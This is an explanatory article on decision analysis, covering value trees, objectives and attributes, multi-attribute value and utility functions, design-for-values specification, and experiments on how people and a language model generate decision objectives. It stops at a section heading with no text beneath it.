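# Decomposing Abstract Goals into Measurable Attributes: Value Trees, Multi-Attribute Utility and Preference Logics

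## Outcomes, objectives and attributes

Decision analysis is the discipline of choosing among alternatives by making explicit what one wants, what might happen and how one would rank the results. Most choices worth analysing involve several aims, which tend to be abstract, such as a family's wish for a comfortable house or an aviation authority's for a safe airport. Nobody can observe comfort or safety directly, so decision analysts split each aim into narrower ones until every piece can be measured or looked up. Multi-attribute utility theory is the mathematics of combining the pieces into one judgement. Computer scientists later adopted the same structure, often without the numbers, for artificial agents that have to choose on somebody's behalf and explain the choice.

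Suppose an agent, human or artificial, wants comfort and is choosing between a house with 100 square metres of floor space and one with 50. The agent can't tell which house is more comfortable until it has decided whether comfort depends on floor space, and whether it also depends on noise, heating or the distance to the motorway. It then has to find something observable to represent each of these.

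### The basic terms

An *outcome* is everything that results from a decision and matters to the agent. In *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions* (2011), a paper on how artificial agents might justify their choices, Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues ask that the set of possible outcomes distinguish every consequence the agent cares about and might affect. They allow an outcome to include effects in the far future and even how pleasant the action itself was. The outcome of buying a house, for example, includes the debt and the neighbours as well as the house. Other authors call an outcome a "consequence" or "prospect".

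A *preference order* ranks outcomes. Write x ≤ y for "y is at least as good as x". Van der Weide and colleagues require only two things of this relation:

- It is reflexive: x ≤ x for every outcome x.
- It is transitive: if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z.

Mathematicians call such a relation a preorder. Neither condition requires the agent to rank every pair. If x ≤ y and y ≤ x both hold, the agent is indifferent between x and y; if neither holds, the two are incomparable for it. If one of two houses becomes a dollar cheaper, an agent that was indifferent between them and likes to save money will take that one, while an agent that could not compare them may still be unable to choose.

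An *objective* is something the agent wants more or less of, such as comfort or expense. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, note that other writers call it a criterion, a goal or a value attribute. They separate *fundamental objectives*, which a person wants for their own sake in the decision at hand, from *means objectives*, which a person wants because they help to achieve something else. Whether an objective is fundamental depends on the person as well as the decision. In their example of a student who wants to learn more, knowledge is fundamental if the student enjoys knowing the subject, but it is a means to a higher salary if the student takes the course only to get a pay rise.

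An *attribute* is an observable property of outcomes, with a set of possible levels, that measures an objective. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes it as a scale for measuring the degree to which an objective is achieved, such as profit in 1975 in thousands of dollars. Each outcome has exactly one level of each attribute. The levels of some attributes, such as a house's floor area, have an obvious order, but those of others, such as its location (downtown, suburb or village), have none until the agent says which it prefers and in what respect.

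Objectives and attributes can be hard to tell apart. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, lists "comfort level" among the attributes of a new home, next to view and price. On Keeney's definition, comfort is an attribute only once somebody has built a scale for it, which requires deciding what comfort is. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, say more generally that attributes clarify what an objective means. Attributes can also narrow that meaning. People who draw up air pollution standards have usually looked at parts per million of various pollutants, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, although the people affected also care about health, visibility and jobs.

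A *value tree* has an overall objective at the top, its *sub-objectives* below, and attributes at the bottom. *Innovations in the Science and Practice of Decision Analysis* (Dyer and Smith, 2021) gives a small example in which the search for the "best automobile" splits into cost, performance and appearance, and cost splits into attributes related to purchase price and maintenance.

### Three houses

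Van der Weide and colleagues work through a larger example. An agent, α, lives in a suburb and has just had a raise. A broker shows it two houses, one downtown and one in a village, and α may also stay where it is. It knows neither house and cannot immediately say whether it prefers either to its own. The broker supplies three attributes.

| Outcome | Neighbourhood | Floor area | Acquisition price |
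|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the current house | suburb | 60 m² | $0 |
| Buy the downtown house | downtown | 50 m² | $220,000 |
| Buy the village house | village | 100 m² | $190,000 |

The current house has a price of zero because α already lives in it and staying costs nothing more.

Agent α cares about costs, fun and comfort. Fun, for α, means having people around and going out to dinner or drinks with friends, so it depends on how central the neighbourhood is. No single attribute seems adequate to α as a measure of comfort, so it splits comfort into quietness and size. The tree looks like this:

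- What α wants overall
  - Low costs
    - measured by acquisition price
  - Fun
    - Centrality, measured by neighbourhood (from worst to best: suburb, village, downtown)
  - Comfort
    - Quietness, measured by neighbourhood (from worst to best: downtown, suburb, village)
    - Size, measured by floor area

Neighbourhood appears twice, with a different order each time. The observable fact is the same in both places, and the sub-objective above it supplies the ranking. (It may seem odd to put a village above a suburb for centrality. Elsewhere in the paper the same order of neighbourhoods stands for sociability, which is closer to what α means by fun.)

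α can use the tree to compare the houses one objective at a time. The village house is the quietest and largest, the downtown house is the noisiest and smallest, and the current house is in between on both counts, so α can rank them on comfort without weighing quiet against space. On fun, the order from best to worst is downtown, village, current house. On costs, it is current house, village, downtown.

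These three rankings do not determine a choice. The village house beats the current one on fun and comfort but costs $190,000 more. Both houses beat the downtown one on costs and comfort but lose to it on fun. If α ranked one outcome above another only when all three objectives agreed, every pair would be incomparable. After splitting the goal into objectives, α can see exactly what it would be trading for what, but it still has to decide which trade to make.

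For van der Weide and colleagues, much of the tree's use is that people can also challenge it. Somebody may object that α has left out maintenance, taxes and heating, which are costs as well. Abbas's treatment of house-buying suggests how to add them without counting anything twice. A buyer who cares about the total cost cares about maintenance only as part of that total, and would be indifferent between two otherwise identical houses with different maintenance bills and the same total. Maintenance then belongs inside the cost figure. It would need a separate place in the tree only if the buyer valued low maintenance for its own sake, for example as something to boast about to friends.

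Another agent, β, has won the lottery and does not care about costs. For β, fun means being close to nature. Comfort includes quietness and size, as it does for α, but β has a car and adds parking space, which the broker's list does not cover. The paper does not rank the neighbourhoods by closeness to nature. If the village comes first, as one would expect, the village house is best for β on everything in the table, and only parking could change that choice.

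If asked which house is the most fun, α will choose the downtown house and β the village house, even if they agree on every fact about the houses. They have different value trees for "fun", so a designer who tells an artificial agent only to "maximise fun" has not specified which tree to use.

### Scores for sure outcomes and scores for gambles

One way out of α's impasse is to give every outcome a number. A *value function* does this for outcomes known for certain. It assigns y at least as high a number as x exactly when y is at least as good as x. Abbas illustrates the need for one with jobs that differ in salary and vacation. A job with $400,000 a year and six days off is clearly better than one with $200,000 and six days, or one with $400,000 and three. Comparing it with a job that offers $600,000 and five days takes more thought, and a value function records the result. The most popular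 kind adds up a weighted score for each attribute, which is legitimate only if the agent's preferences meet certain conditions. Because two numbers can always be compared, an agent that adopts any value function can no longer leave a pair of outcomes unranked.

Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, use an example from an older textbook. A new doctor has offers of assistant professorships in five cities and, leaving salary and prestige aside, scores the locations: San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15, Ann Arbor 0. Only the order of these numbers matters for choosing a city, so 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 would work as well. Smith and Dyer also take the scores to mean that moving from Boston to San Francisco (40 points) is a bigger improvement for the doctor than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15 points). They call a function that includes this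 extra information a *measurable* value function. Some economists have never accepted the idea, because no choice the doctor could make, real or hypothetical, corresponds to comparing two improvements. Mark Machina wrote that if someone asked him to make such a comparison, he would ask what the question meant.

The doctor's scores are unreliable for choosing between options with uncertain outcomes. Suppose she can have Boston for certain, or toss a coin for San Francisco or Ann Arbor. The coin toss averages 50 points against Boston's 60, which favours Boston. Squaring all the scores gives an equally good value function, since the five cities keep the same ranking, but the coin toss now averages 5,000 against Boston's 3,600, which favours the coin toss.

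A *utility function* removes the ambiguity because its numbers come from choices between gambles. In the procedure Abbas describes, the analyst assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome, here San Francisco, and 0 to the worst, Ann Arbor. The analyst then asks the doctor what chance of San Francisco, with Ann Arbor otherwise, would be exactly as good to her as Boston for certain. If she answers 70 per cent, Boston has a utility of 0.7. The coin toss has an expected utility of only 0.5, so she should take Boston.

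The same numbers can be used to evaluate more complicated gambles. Suppose Chicago has utility 0.3, and an employer will send her to Boston or Chicago with equal probability. She can replace each city with the gamble she considers equivalent to it. Her overall chance of San Francisco is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, so the offer is exactly as good as the coin toss. In general, if outcome j has probability p_j and utility u_j, the expected utility Σ p_j u_j equals the chance of the best outcome in an equivalent gamble between the best and the worst. An agent can therefore rank risky prospects by expected utility, provided it accepts the axioms of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. One of those axioms is that the agent may swap an outcome for a gamble it considers equivalent.

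Every utility function is therefore also a value function, but not every value function is a utility function. α knows the level of every attribute for each house, so a value function is enough. If the quiet of the village depended on whether the council built a road there, α would need a utility function.

### Where the method came from

Raiffa (1969), in *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*, described a hierarchical procedure for arriving at a list of attributes, with examples from medical treatment and from transport in the Northeast Corridor of the United States. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa circulated a book manuscript in 1975 as *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*. It was published in 1976 as *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* and became the standard account of the theory and its application. In *Value-Focused Thinking*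 (1992), Keeney shifted the emphasis to identifying objectives. He complains in the preface that books on decision-making explain how to evaluate alternatives once an objective function is given, but not how to articulate the objectives behind it. Researchers on artificial agents reached the same question through the theory of argument. In 2006 Katie Atkinson, Trevor Bench-Capon and Peter McBurney published a model in which an agent defends an action by the values it promotes, and in 2009 Leila Amgoud and Henri Prade published one in which agents argue for decisions from a ranked list of goals. Van der Weide and colleagues point out that an agent in the 2006 model cannot explain what a value such as fun consists of, and that an agent in the 2009 model cannot defend the goals themselves. In a workshop paper of 2009 and the house-buying paper of 2011, they adopt Keeney and Raiffa's decomposition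 but represent each objective by an ordering of outcomes, which they call a *perspective*, instead of numerical scores.

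## How an objective is split, and how complete the split is

Agent α got from comfort to quietness and size by answering the question "what do you mean by that?" Asking it again about each answer leads further down the tree. Quietness, for example, might mean no traffic at night, or no neighbours audible through the wall. Asking "why does that matter?" leads up the tree. Suppose α had begun by telling the broker that it wanted a house in the centre. If the broker asks why, α will say that it could then see friends without planning ahead, and if asked why that matters, that seeing them is fun. Fun is the objective, and a central address is one way to get it. If the broker had just written down "central", α might never have looked at a village with a busy square.

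Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, advise analysts to ask "Why is this objective important?" about every objective a client lists, because the answers often reveal fundamental objectives the client had not mentioned. Two analysts who ask the same questions may still build different trees. *Structuring Value Attributes*, published in *Interfaces*, offers two systematic methods but still calls the structuring of decision problems "more art than science".

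The upward question has no natural end. α wants fun because it wants a good life, but nearly everything α does affects how good its life is, so that objective doesn't help α choose among three houses. The tree should start at the highest objective that the choice can noticeably affect. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, a 2025 study of objectives written by language models, Simon and Siebert found lists that started too high. For appraising junior enlisted soldiers, the model proposed objectives such as mission readiness, which is hard to trace to one soldier.

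### Parts, means and kinds

If asked what it means by comfort, α might answer "plenty of room", "being far from the motorway" or "comfort like a good hotel's, not a farmhouse's". Only plenty of room is a part of comfort. More room makes the house more comfortable for α if everything else stays the same, and α needs no further fact about the world to know this. Distance from the motorway is a means to comfort because traffic is noisy, and α would stop caring about it if the council put up a good noise barrier. Hotel comfort is a kind of comfort. It is a complete way of being comfortable, so a house that has it lacks nothing by not having farmhouse comfort too.

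Mixing these up distorts the comparison of alternatives. If α gave hotel comfort and farmhouse comfort separate branches and added up the scores, a perfect house of either kind would score as only half comfortable. If it gave distance from the motorway its own branch next to quietness, it would count the noise twice. Means objectives are still worth writing down, because they suggest new alternatives. Once α sees that it cares about the motorway only because of the noise, it can ask what triple glazing would cost.

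Means also fit badly into a tree because one means can serve several ends. Insulation, for example, makes a house both quieter and cheaper to heat. When Keeney worked out the objectives of Seagate Software, which he advised in the 1990s, he drew them as a network. Bond and colleagues explain that an arrow between two objectives in this network means that achieving one affects how far the company achieves the other.

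An analyst can tell a means from a fundamental objective by asking whether someone would still want it if they could get the end another way. Suppose two students want to learn more, one for a pay rise and the other for the pleasure of knowing the subject. If both were offered the pay rise without the course, the first would skip the lectures and the second would still go. Many real students want both, and for them knowledge and salary are separate fundamental objectives. The course's expected effect on their salary then belongs under salary. An analyst who also gives knowledge extra credit because it leads to better pay counts the pay twice.

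Whether an objective is an end or a means can depend on who is deciding. Simon and Siebert discuss energy planning in a defence department, where many officials treat a less vulnerable energy supply as an end in itself, though for the organisation as a whole it is a means to mission capability and the safety of personnel.

Privacy is harder to classify. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2018) reports a lecture in which Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, suggested that privacy may matter because it is arguably a precondition for moral autonomy. If autonomy requires privacy, nobody can imagine getting autonomy by another route, so the test can't show whether privacy is a means to autonomy or a part of it. The answer depends on what one takes autonomy to be, and asking people about their preferences won't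 settle that.

### What a good set of objectives looks like

In their 1976 book, Keeney and Raiffa set five requirements that the attributes at the bottom of the tree must meet as a set. The requirements work equally well for objectives, and each is easy to violate.

- The set should be *complete*, covering everything that could reasonably affect the choice. Simon and Siebert asked a language model for objectives in planning the evacuation of large buildings. It produced twenty, none of which dealt with risks to the responders or with the effects on friends and relatives.
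- It should be *operational*, so that the agent can get the information it needs to judge each alternative. α may want neighbours it gets on with, but if it can't meet them before it buys, it can't score any house on this.
- It should be *decomposable*, so that the agent can judge each objective separately and then put the judgements together. Energy planners who list "few attacks on the supply" and "little damage per attack" can't do so, because how much the number of attacks matters depends on the damage each one does. One team of analysts solved this by merging the two into a single objective, vulnerability.
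- It should be *non-redundant*, so that nothing counts twice.
- It should be *small*. If α cares only about total space, a separate objective for the floor area of every room adds work and nothing else.

Double counting can make an agent overpay. Suppose the quiet of the village is worth $30,000 to α. If α's tree contains both quietness and distance from the motorway, and α credits the village house with $30,000 under each, it will pay up to $60,000 for that quiet.

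Neighbourhood also appears twice in α's tree, under centrality and under quietness, but this is not double counting, because these are separate concerns and a house's neighbourhood bears on both. To find redundancy, one has to look at the reasons for wanting things, because the list of attributes alone doesn't show it.

Keeney later expanded the list to nine requirements, which Simon and Siebert use for their scoring. Two of the additions are that objectives should be *controllable* and *essential*. An objective is controllable if the choice of alternative can affect how well the agent does on it. Being near good schools is not controllable if all the houses on offer are in the same school district, even if the buyer cares about schools. An objective is essential if the agent has to consider it to find the best alternative. Whether an objective meets these two requirements depends on the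 alternatives available, so a set of objectives that is right for one choice may need changing for the next, even if the agent's values stay the same.

### When to stop

α can stop splitting an objective once it has an attribute that it accepts as a measure of it. Size needs no further analysis because α is content to measure it by floor area. It can stop sooner if more detail couldn't change the choice. Keeney and Raiffa recommend a test of importance for this: leave the objective out and ask whether a different alternative could then come out best. If not, the tree doesn't need it. The test has a weakness, since ten minor objectives can each fail it and still matter together, so α should also try leaving them out as a group.

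When α can stop splitting an objective depends on the alternatives. As long as the three houses rank in the same order on quietness and size, α doesn't need to examine either attribute more closely. If the broker finds a fourth house that is silent but tiny, α will have to work out how much quiet it would give up for space, and perhaps what it wants the space for.

An objective can be useful even if it is left out of the final calculation. Bond and colleagues (2010) describe a hypothetical decision with 30 objectives. Of these, 19 might help generate alternatives, 12 might help represent stakeholders' concerns, and 8 might help screen out obviously inferior options, while only 5 enter the formal comparison of the remaining options. They also accept that an analyst may omit a fundamental objective if it is relatively unimportant or its implications are already obvious. The conflict between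 completeness and smallness is largely resolved because the two requirements can apply to different lists. Another reason to keep the final list short is that people tend to give an objective more total weight when it is divided into more pieces.

### From animal welfare to square centimetres

α has so far been the only judge of what comfort means. When a split binds other people, or animals, they or their advocates can ask whether it is a good one. Van de Poel dealt with this in a 2013 book chapter about housing for laying hens, of which *Chapter 20 Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2023), a post on an engineering-philosophy blog, gives a detailed summary.

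Engineers designed the original battery cages for economic efficiency. Their requirements concerned things like the number of eggs per hen and how efficiently the hens turned feed into eggs. Critics objected that the cages neglected the animals' welfare, and once European regulators took this up, they had to decide what welfare demanded of a cage. Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural surroundings, supplied an answer in the form of "ethological needs". The resulting hierarchy looks roughly like this:

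- Animal welfare
  - Enough living space
    - at least 450 cm² of floor per hen
    - a height of at least 40 cm over at least 65% of the floor
  - Somewhere to lay
    - a nest
  - Freedom to scratch and take dust baths
    - suitable litter
  - Rest on perches
    - at least 15 cm of perch per hen

The figures for living space come from van de Poel's lecture, and the other requirements come from the EU directive on "enriched" cages, which EU Monitor's *Richtlijn 1999/74* summarises. Van de Poel calls the top level a value, the middle level norms and the bottom level design requirements. In a value tree, the norms would be sub-objectives. Unlike attributes alone, the numerical requirements set a minimum, so a cage with 440 cm² per hen fails and one with 2,000 cm² gets no extra credit.

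Van de Poel's main point is that nobody can deduce a lower level from the one above it. One attempt to specify "enough living space" is 450 cm², which is less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. The directive has required at least 750 cm² in enriched cages since 2002, and has prohibited unenriched cages since 2012. Neither figure follows from the phrase itself, so somebody who knows about hens and cages has to make a judgement.

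To move up the hierarchy, the designer asks what each requirement is *for the sake of*. Hens get more floor space for the sake of their welfare, not the reverse. Asking this about an existing design can uncover values that nobody stated, as it would for a cage whose specifications cover only eggs and feed. A requirement can be for the sake of a value as a means to it or as a part of it, and van de Poel thinks his hierarchies are closer to Keeney's means-ends networks than to trees of fundamental objectives.

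If the lower levels don't follow logically from the higher ones, a designer needs some other way to defend them. Van de Poel sets two conditions:

- Each norm must be an appropriate response to the value.
- The norms must together be sufficient to respond to the value properly.

A norm of high egg production violates the first condition because it responds to efficiency, even if a farmer argues that contented hens lay more. A rule that covers only floor space violates the second, because a hen with plenty of room but no litter still can't take a dust bath. A designer can't defend 450 cm² just by pointing out that welfare matters, because each step from welfare to that figure must also be sound.

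These conditions leave room for disagreement about what welfare is. The report on the Delft lecture criticises van de Poel's three-level diagram for lacking a fourth level between the value and the norms. Ethologists took welfare to be the satisfaction of needs that hens have in natural conditions. Somebody who takes it to be how hens feel might start from measurements of stress and arrive at different norms. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, gives more attention to this step of defining the value and calls it conceptualisation. Conceptualisation clarifies a value largely independently of context, while specification works out what the value requires in a particular context. For example, if privacy in a health app means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control over one's own data, the app may collect more, but it needs an interface through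 which users can grant and withdraw permission.

Even people who agree on the parts of welfare may not agree on how much each part counts. Fraser (1995), in *Science, Values and Animal Welfare*, observes that some concepts group several attributes because they serve a common function, and that nobody can establish the relative importance of those attributes entirely objectively. If welfare is such a concept, ethologists can find out that hens need both nests and space, but not how much space a nest is worth. Comfort seems to be the same sort of concept, although α can at least consult its own preferences about it.

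A member of the Delft audience asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare shouldn't refuse to design battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question was morally important but said his approach did not cover it. A decision analyst is in the same position, because the analyst asks the downward question only after somebody has settled what the decision is about.

### Specifying an end

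Van de Poel's idea of specification has a precedent in moral philosophy. Henry Richardson, whose *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* he cites, argued in the 1990s that people can reason about what to want for its own sake as well as about how to get it. Philosophers had tended to assume that someone with two conflicting principles must either deduce an answer from a higher principle or weigh one against the other. Richardson added a third option, making one of the principles more specific. For him, a norm specifies a more general one if whatever satisfies the specific norm also satisfies the general one, and if it narrows the general norm by adding relevant detail about what should be done, when, how or by whom.

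α could use this on the conflict between fun and comfort. As long as fun requires a central address, the quiet village house does badly on it. But α might specify fun as "two evenings a week with friends", and if the village has a late train, the conflict disappears without any weighing. Van de Poel recommends the same move to designers under the name of respecification: try other adequate specifications of the conflicting values until the requirements are compatible.

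α may be talking itself into the village house. Richardson's safeguard against this is coherence, which means that a new specification is justified to the extent that it fits with and supports the other things the agent accepts on reflection. α told the broker that it likes seeing friends *without planning ahead*, and a train timetable doesn't fit well with that. If α believes what it said, two planned evenings a week are not an acceptable specification of fun, however convenient they would be. Coherence is a fairly weak constraint, though, because an agent that wants the house badly enough can instead revise its belief about how it likes to see friends.

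### How much people leave out

All of this assumes that the agent can list what matters to it. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested that assumption on business students. Participants wrote down every objective they considered relevant to a decision. They then saw a master list of around 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them and matched these to their own entries. If a ticked objective had no match, the participant had missed something they themselves considered relevant.

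The first two experiments were about choosing a business school, which the participants had recently done. In the second, they ranked their objectives a week after writing them down, to make them less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The third was about choosing a summer internship, which the participants were doing at the time. They had a week to think about it, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people.

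| | Business school, first experiment | Business school, second experiment | Summer internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Relevant objectives listed unaided | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Relevant objectives missed | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Missed their most important objective | 10% | 35% | not ranked |
| Missed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | not ranked |

Participants missed about half of their relevant objectives in every experiment, and the missed ones mattered to them. The internship students rated the missed objectives 6.8 out of 9 for importance on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed. An ordinary objective from the master list, which Bond and colleagues had included for comparison, got 4.7.

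Bond and colleagues argue that lack of effort doesn't explain the missed objectives. If it did, the people who listed the fewest objectives should have missed the most, but the correlation in the first experiment was slightly positive (0.18, not statistically distinguishable from zero). Nearly everyone also listed some objectives outside their own top ten, which suggests that people hadn't stopped after the obvious ones. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who cares about many things has more to list and more to miss, which pushes the correlation up even if laziness pushes it down. The internship experiment is better evidence, since a week of thinking time made no visible difference to the proportion missed.

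A more serious problem is that Bond and colleagues deliberately did not separate fundamental objectives from means, so a "missed" objective may be only a means to one that the participant had named. The master list for internships includes "enhances my resume", "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers" and "could lead to a full-time offer from that firm". A student who had written only "get a good job" had arguably named the end that all three serve. Participants could match one general entry to several items on the list, which reduces the problem, and Bond and colleagues thought that they did so too generously. One participant matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts. Still, missing 7.6 objectives does not mean missing 7.6 branches of a value tree. Bond and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiments did not test whether the omissions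 lead to worse choices, although an agent that optimises an incomplete tree will sacrifice whatever is missing from it.

The Seagate case is closer to practice. Keeney interviewed twelve executives for about an hour each, prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and sent each a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, which the group agreed represented what the company wanted. The average executive had mentioned 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had mentioned more than half. The method partly explains the low percentage, because each additional interview can lengthen the combined list and so lower everyone's share. But these executives ran the company, and they had time, motivation and a professional interviewer.

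### What helps

In 2010 Bond and colleagues studied why people miss objectives. They had 94 students list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them what they had missed and asked why. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% said in one way or another that they had thought too narrowly, and 36% that they hadn't thought hard enough, so the objection about effort was partly right.

Bond and colleagues reanalyzed the earlier data, and the results seemed to confirm the narrowness. They divided each master list into four categories and ranked the categories for each person by how many objectives that person had listed in them. In one experiment, people listed 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst, compared with the 1.84 and 1.36 expected if they had listed the same proportion in every category. But some gap would appear even if people recalled their objectives at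 random, because the ranking puts whichever category did best by luck at the top. The students' own explanations are probably better evidence of the narrowness.

Three further experiments compared ways of prompting people. Twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for a dissertation topic, then added another 4.5 on a page divided into categories such as "personal objectives after graduating". Either the categories or the second attempt could explain the additions. MBA students who were given categories at the start wrote longer lists than students without any help but missed just as many objectives (7.9). Students who were given four examples missed more (10.8). Similarly, in memory experiments, seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall.

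In the largest experiment, 295 MBA students made a second attempt at listing their objectives for an internship, each with one of six prompts. Five of the prompts began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first and that the missing ones are just as important.

| Prompt for the second attempt | Objectives added, on average | Added at least one |
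|---|---|---|
| "Review your list", no warning | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning only | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, "at least three more" | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, "at least six more" | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, "at least nine more" | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning and categories | 3.56 | 81% |

Inviting people to check their list produced almost no additions, since people who think their list is complete see no reason to add to it. The warning alone multiplied the additions by five. People told to add nine more objectives rated the new ones as highly as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28), which suggests that the additions weren't padding. Bond and colleagues suggest aiming to double the first list. In a group, they recommend that each member do this alone before any discussion, so that people don't drop their own line of thought to follow somebody else's.

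### Objectives from language models

A ready-made master list was the most effective aid in these experiments, but Bond and colleagues noted in 2010 that most individual decisions are unlikely to have one. A language model can now write one for almost any decision in seconds. To test how good such lists are, Simon and Siebert took six published papers in which decision analysts had developed objectives for an organisation or a public policy, on subjects from cybersecurity to drug development. They had GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, produce objectives for the same decisions. They used a simple prompt with only a request for objectives, and a detailed one that added an explanation of Keeney's nine requirements and an instruction to leave out means objectives. Simon and Siebert scored the lists from 1 to 7 on each requirement and had researchers who wrote the original papers check the scores.

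The model did well on requirements that apply to each objective separately, with a median score of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 each for being controllable, measurable and operational. It did badly on requirements that apply to the whole set, with medians of 3 for non-redundancy, 2.75 each for completeness and decomposability, and 2 for conciseness. Most lists had twenty entries, many of which were means to other objectives, such as a short response time for self-driving cars, which matters because it affects safety. The detailed prompt hardly helped, raising 15 of the 54 scores, ten of them by only half a point, and lowering six. Keeney, who reviewed the two lists for evacuating buildings, said that both were "better than most individuals could create" and that neither should be used in a serious analysis.

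Better instructions made more difference. For two of the six decisions, Simon and Siebert added Keeney's techniques for thinking of objectives, such as writing a wish list for an ideal alternative, and had the model revise its answer in response to an expert's critique. The model cut each list to six objectives, and the non-redundancy scores rose from 2 and 2.5 to 5. Completeness rose by a point for cybersecurity and fell by half a point for drug development, so the shorter lists had lost little. A layperson could use the same techniques but probably couldn't provide an expert's critique.

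The raters knew that a model had written the lists, and their scores measure completeness largely against what the experts had published. The model was also small, even for 2025. Simon and Siebert found broadly the same pattern when they reran some of the prompts on larger models of the time, but the models of late 2026 are far more capable and could well give different results.

Simon and Siebert recommend that people who want to use a model now write their own list of objectives first, so that the model's suggestions don't anchor them. This fits the finding that examples made students miss more objectives. They then recommend merging the two lists, asking the model to improve the wording and measurability of individual objectives, and having a person decide which ones to remove. In their demonstration, on energy planning for a defence department, the merged list had nine objectives. The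 analysts combined two of them and removed two others, including operational readiness, which they cut because it mattered only as a means to mission capability.

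## Choosing measurable attributes, and what happens when they are optimised

α's comfort depends on size, which is easy to measure, and quietness, which is harder. α's tree uses the neighbourhood as a proxy for quietness because villages tend to be quieter than suburbs. But a village house next to a church whose clock strikes every quarter-hour would still get the top score.

Keeney and Gregory distinguish three types of attribute.

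- A *natural attribute* is already in general use, and most people interpret it in the same way. Floor area is a natural attribute for the size component of comfort. For the safety of an airport, one could use the number of people killed or seriously injured there each year.
- A *constructed attribute* is a scale that somebody writes for the decision at hand, usually a few levels with a description of each. For comfort, the levels could describe how often noise wakes the occupants. For safety, they could run from "damage to equipment only" to "loss of an aircraft and everyone on board".
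- A *proxy attribute* measures an objective only indirectly, through something that affects it or tends to go with it. Distance from the motorway is a proxy for comfort, and the number of times a year that two aircraft come too close to each other is a proxy for safety.

An attribute's type depends partly on the objective it measures. Floor area is a natural attribute for size but a proxy for overall comfort, since a large house can be cold and noisy.

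Keeney and Gregory also present a decision model for choosing among the three types. The analyst usually looks for a natural attribute first and, if there is none, checks whether splitting the objective further would produce parts that have one. If that fails too, the analyst constructs a scale, and uses a proxy only when there isn't the time or information to do better. Proxies come last because α can say directly how much it minds being woken at night, but has to guess how often a motorway 300 metres away would wake it before it can say how much it minds living there.

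### Five tests for an attribute

Keeney and Gregory want attributes to be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. The following attributes each fail one of these tests.

- *Unambiguous.* "Low, moderate or high noise" fails, because a surveyor who lives under a flight path may call a street quiet that would keep α awake. Two people who know the same facts should pick the same level.
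- *Comprehensive.* The number of deaths fails as a measure of airport safety because it ignores injuries. An attribute should cover every outcome that could occur, and any value judgement built into it should be acceptable. Counting deaths treats a child and a ninety-year-old alike, while counting years of life lost does not, so the analyst has to ask which of these the client accepts.
- *Direct.* The number of fire engines at the airport fails because nobody wants fire engines for their own sake.
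- *Operational.* "Hours of sleep α will lose to noise over the next ten years" fails because nobody can supply the figure before α moves in. The agent must also be able to say how much of the attribute it would give up for something else.
- *Understandable.* The average sound level at night in decibels fails for most house buyers. The scale is logarithmic, so going from 50 to 53 decibels doubles the sound energy, yet most people would barely notice the difference.

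Few attributes pass every test. Lost sleep, for example, is direct but not operational. An average decibel level is operational, but it is less direct and doesn't show that a motorcycle went past at three in the morning. People often accept a less direct proxy because the data already exist.

### A scale for quietness

Suppose α constructs an attribute for quietness. The first draft has five levels, from "very noisy" to "very quiet", and fails the first test. For the second draft, α writes down what the occupants of a house would notice.

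| Level | What the occupants notice |
|---|---|
| 0 | Traffic or neighbours wake them on most nights, even with the windows shut |
| 1 | They sleep through most nights with the windows shut, but hear traffic or neighbours indoors during the day |
| 2 | They hear nothing indoors with the windows shut, but can't sleep with a window open |
| 3 | They can sleep with a window open, but hear traffic or neighbours in the garden |
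| 4 | They hear no traffic or neighbours, indoors or out |

α now tries to think of houses that don't fit. A house next to a nursery school is silent at night, which suggests level 3, but the occupants hear children indoors all day, which suggests level 1. α works away from home and decides that the night should settle such cases. Somebody who works at home would decide the opposite, so the scale contains a value judgement that another buyer shouldn't copy without checking. The church clock is a different problem. It is neither traffic nor a neighbour, so α has to replace those words with "noise from outside the house".

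Next, α needs evidence. It can visit each house on a weekday evening and a Saturday night, and ask the current occupants whether they sleep with the windows open, although the sellers have a reason to say yes. If a friend rates the same houses separately and disagrees, the wording probably needs more work.

The levels are still only a ranking. Moving from 0 to 1 means α can sleep, while moving from 3 to 4 means a more pleasant garden, so scoring the levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and adding them to something else would treat two very different improvements as equal. α has to decide how large each step is, for example by asking how much floor space it would give up for that step. All this is a lot of work for one branch of a small tree, so analysts are tempted to just record the neighbourhood instead.

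### What proxies do to people's judgement

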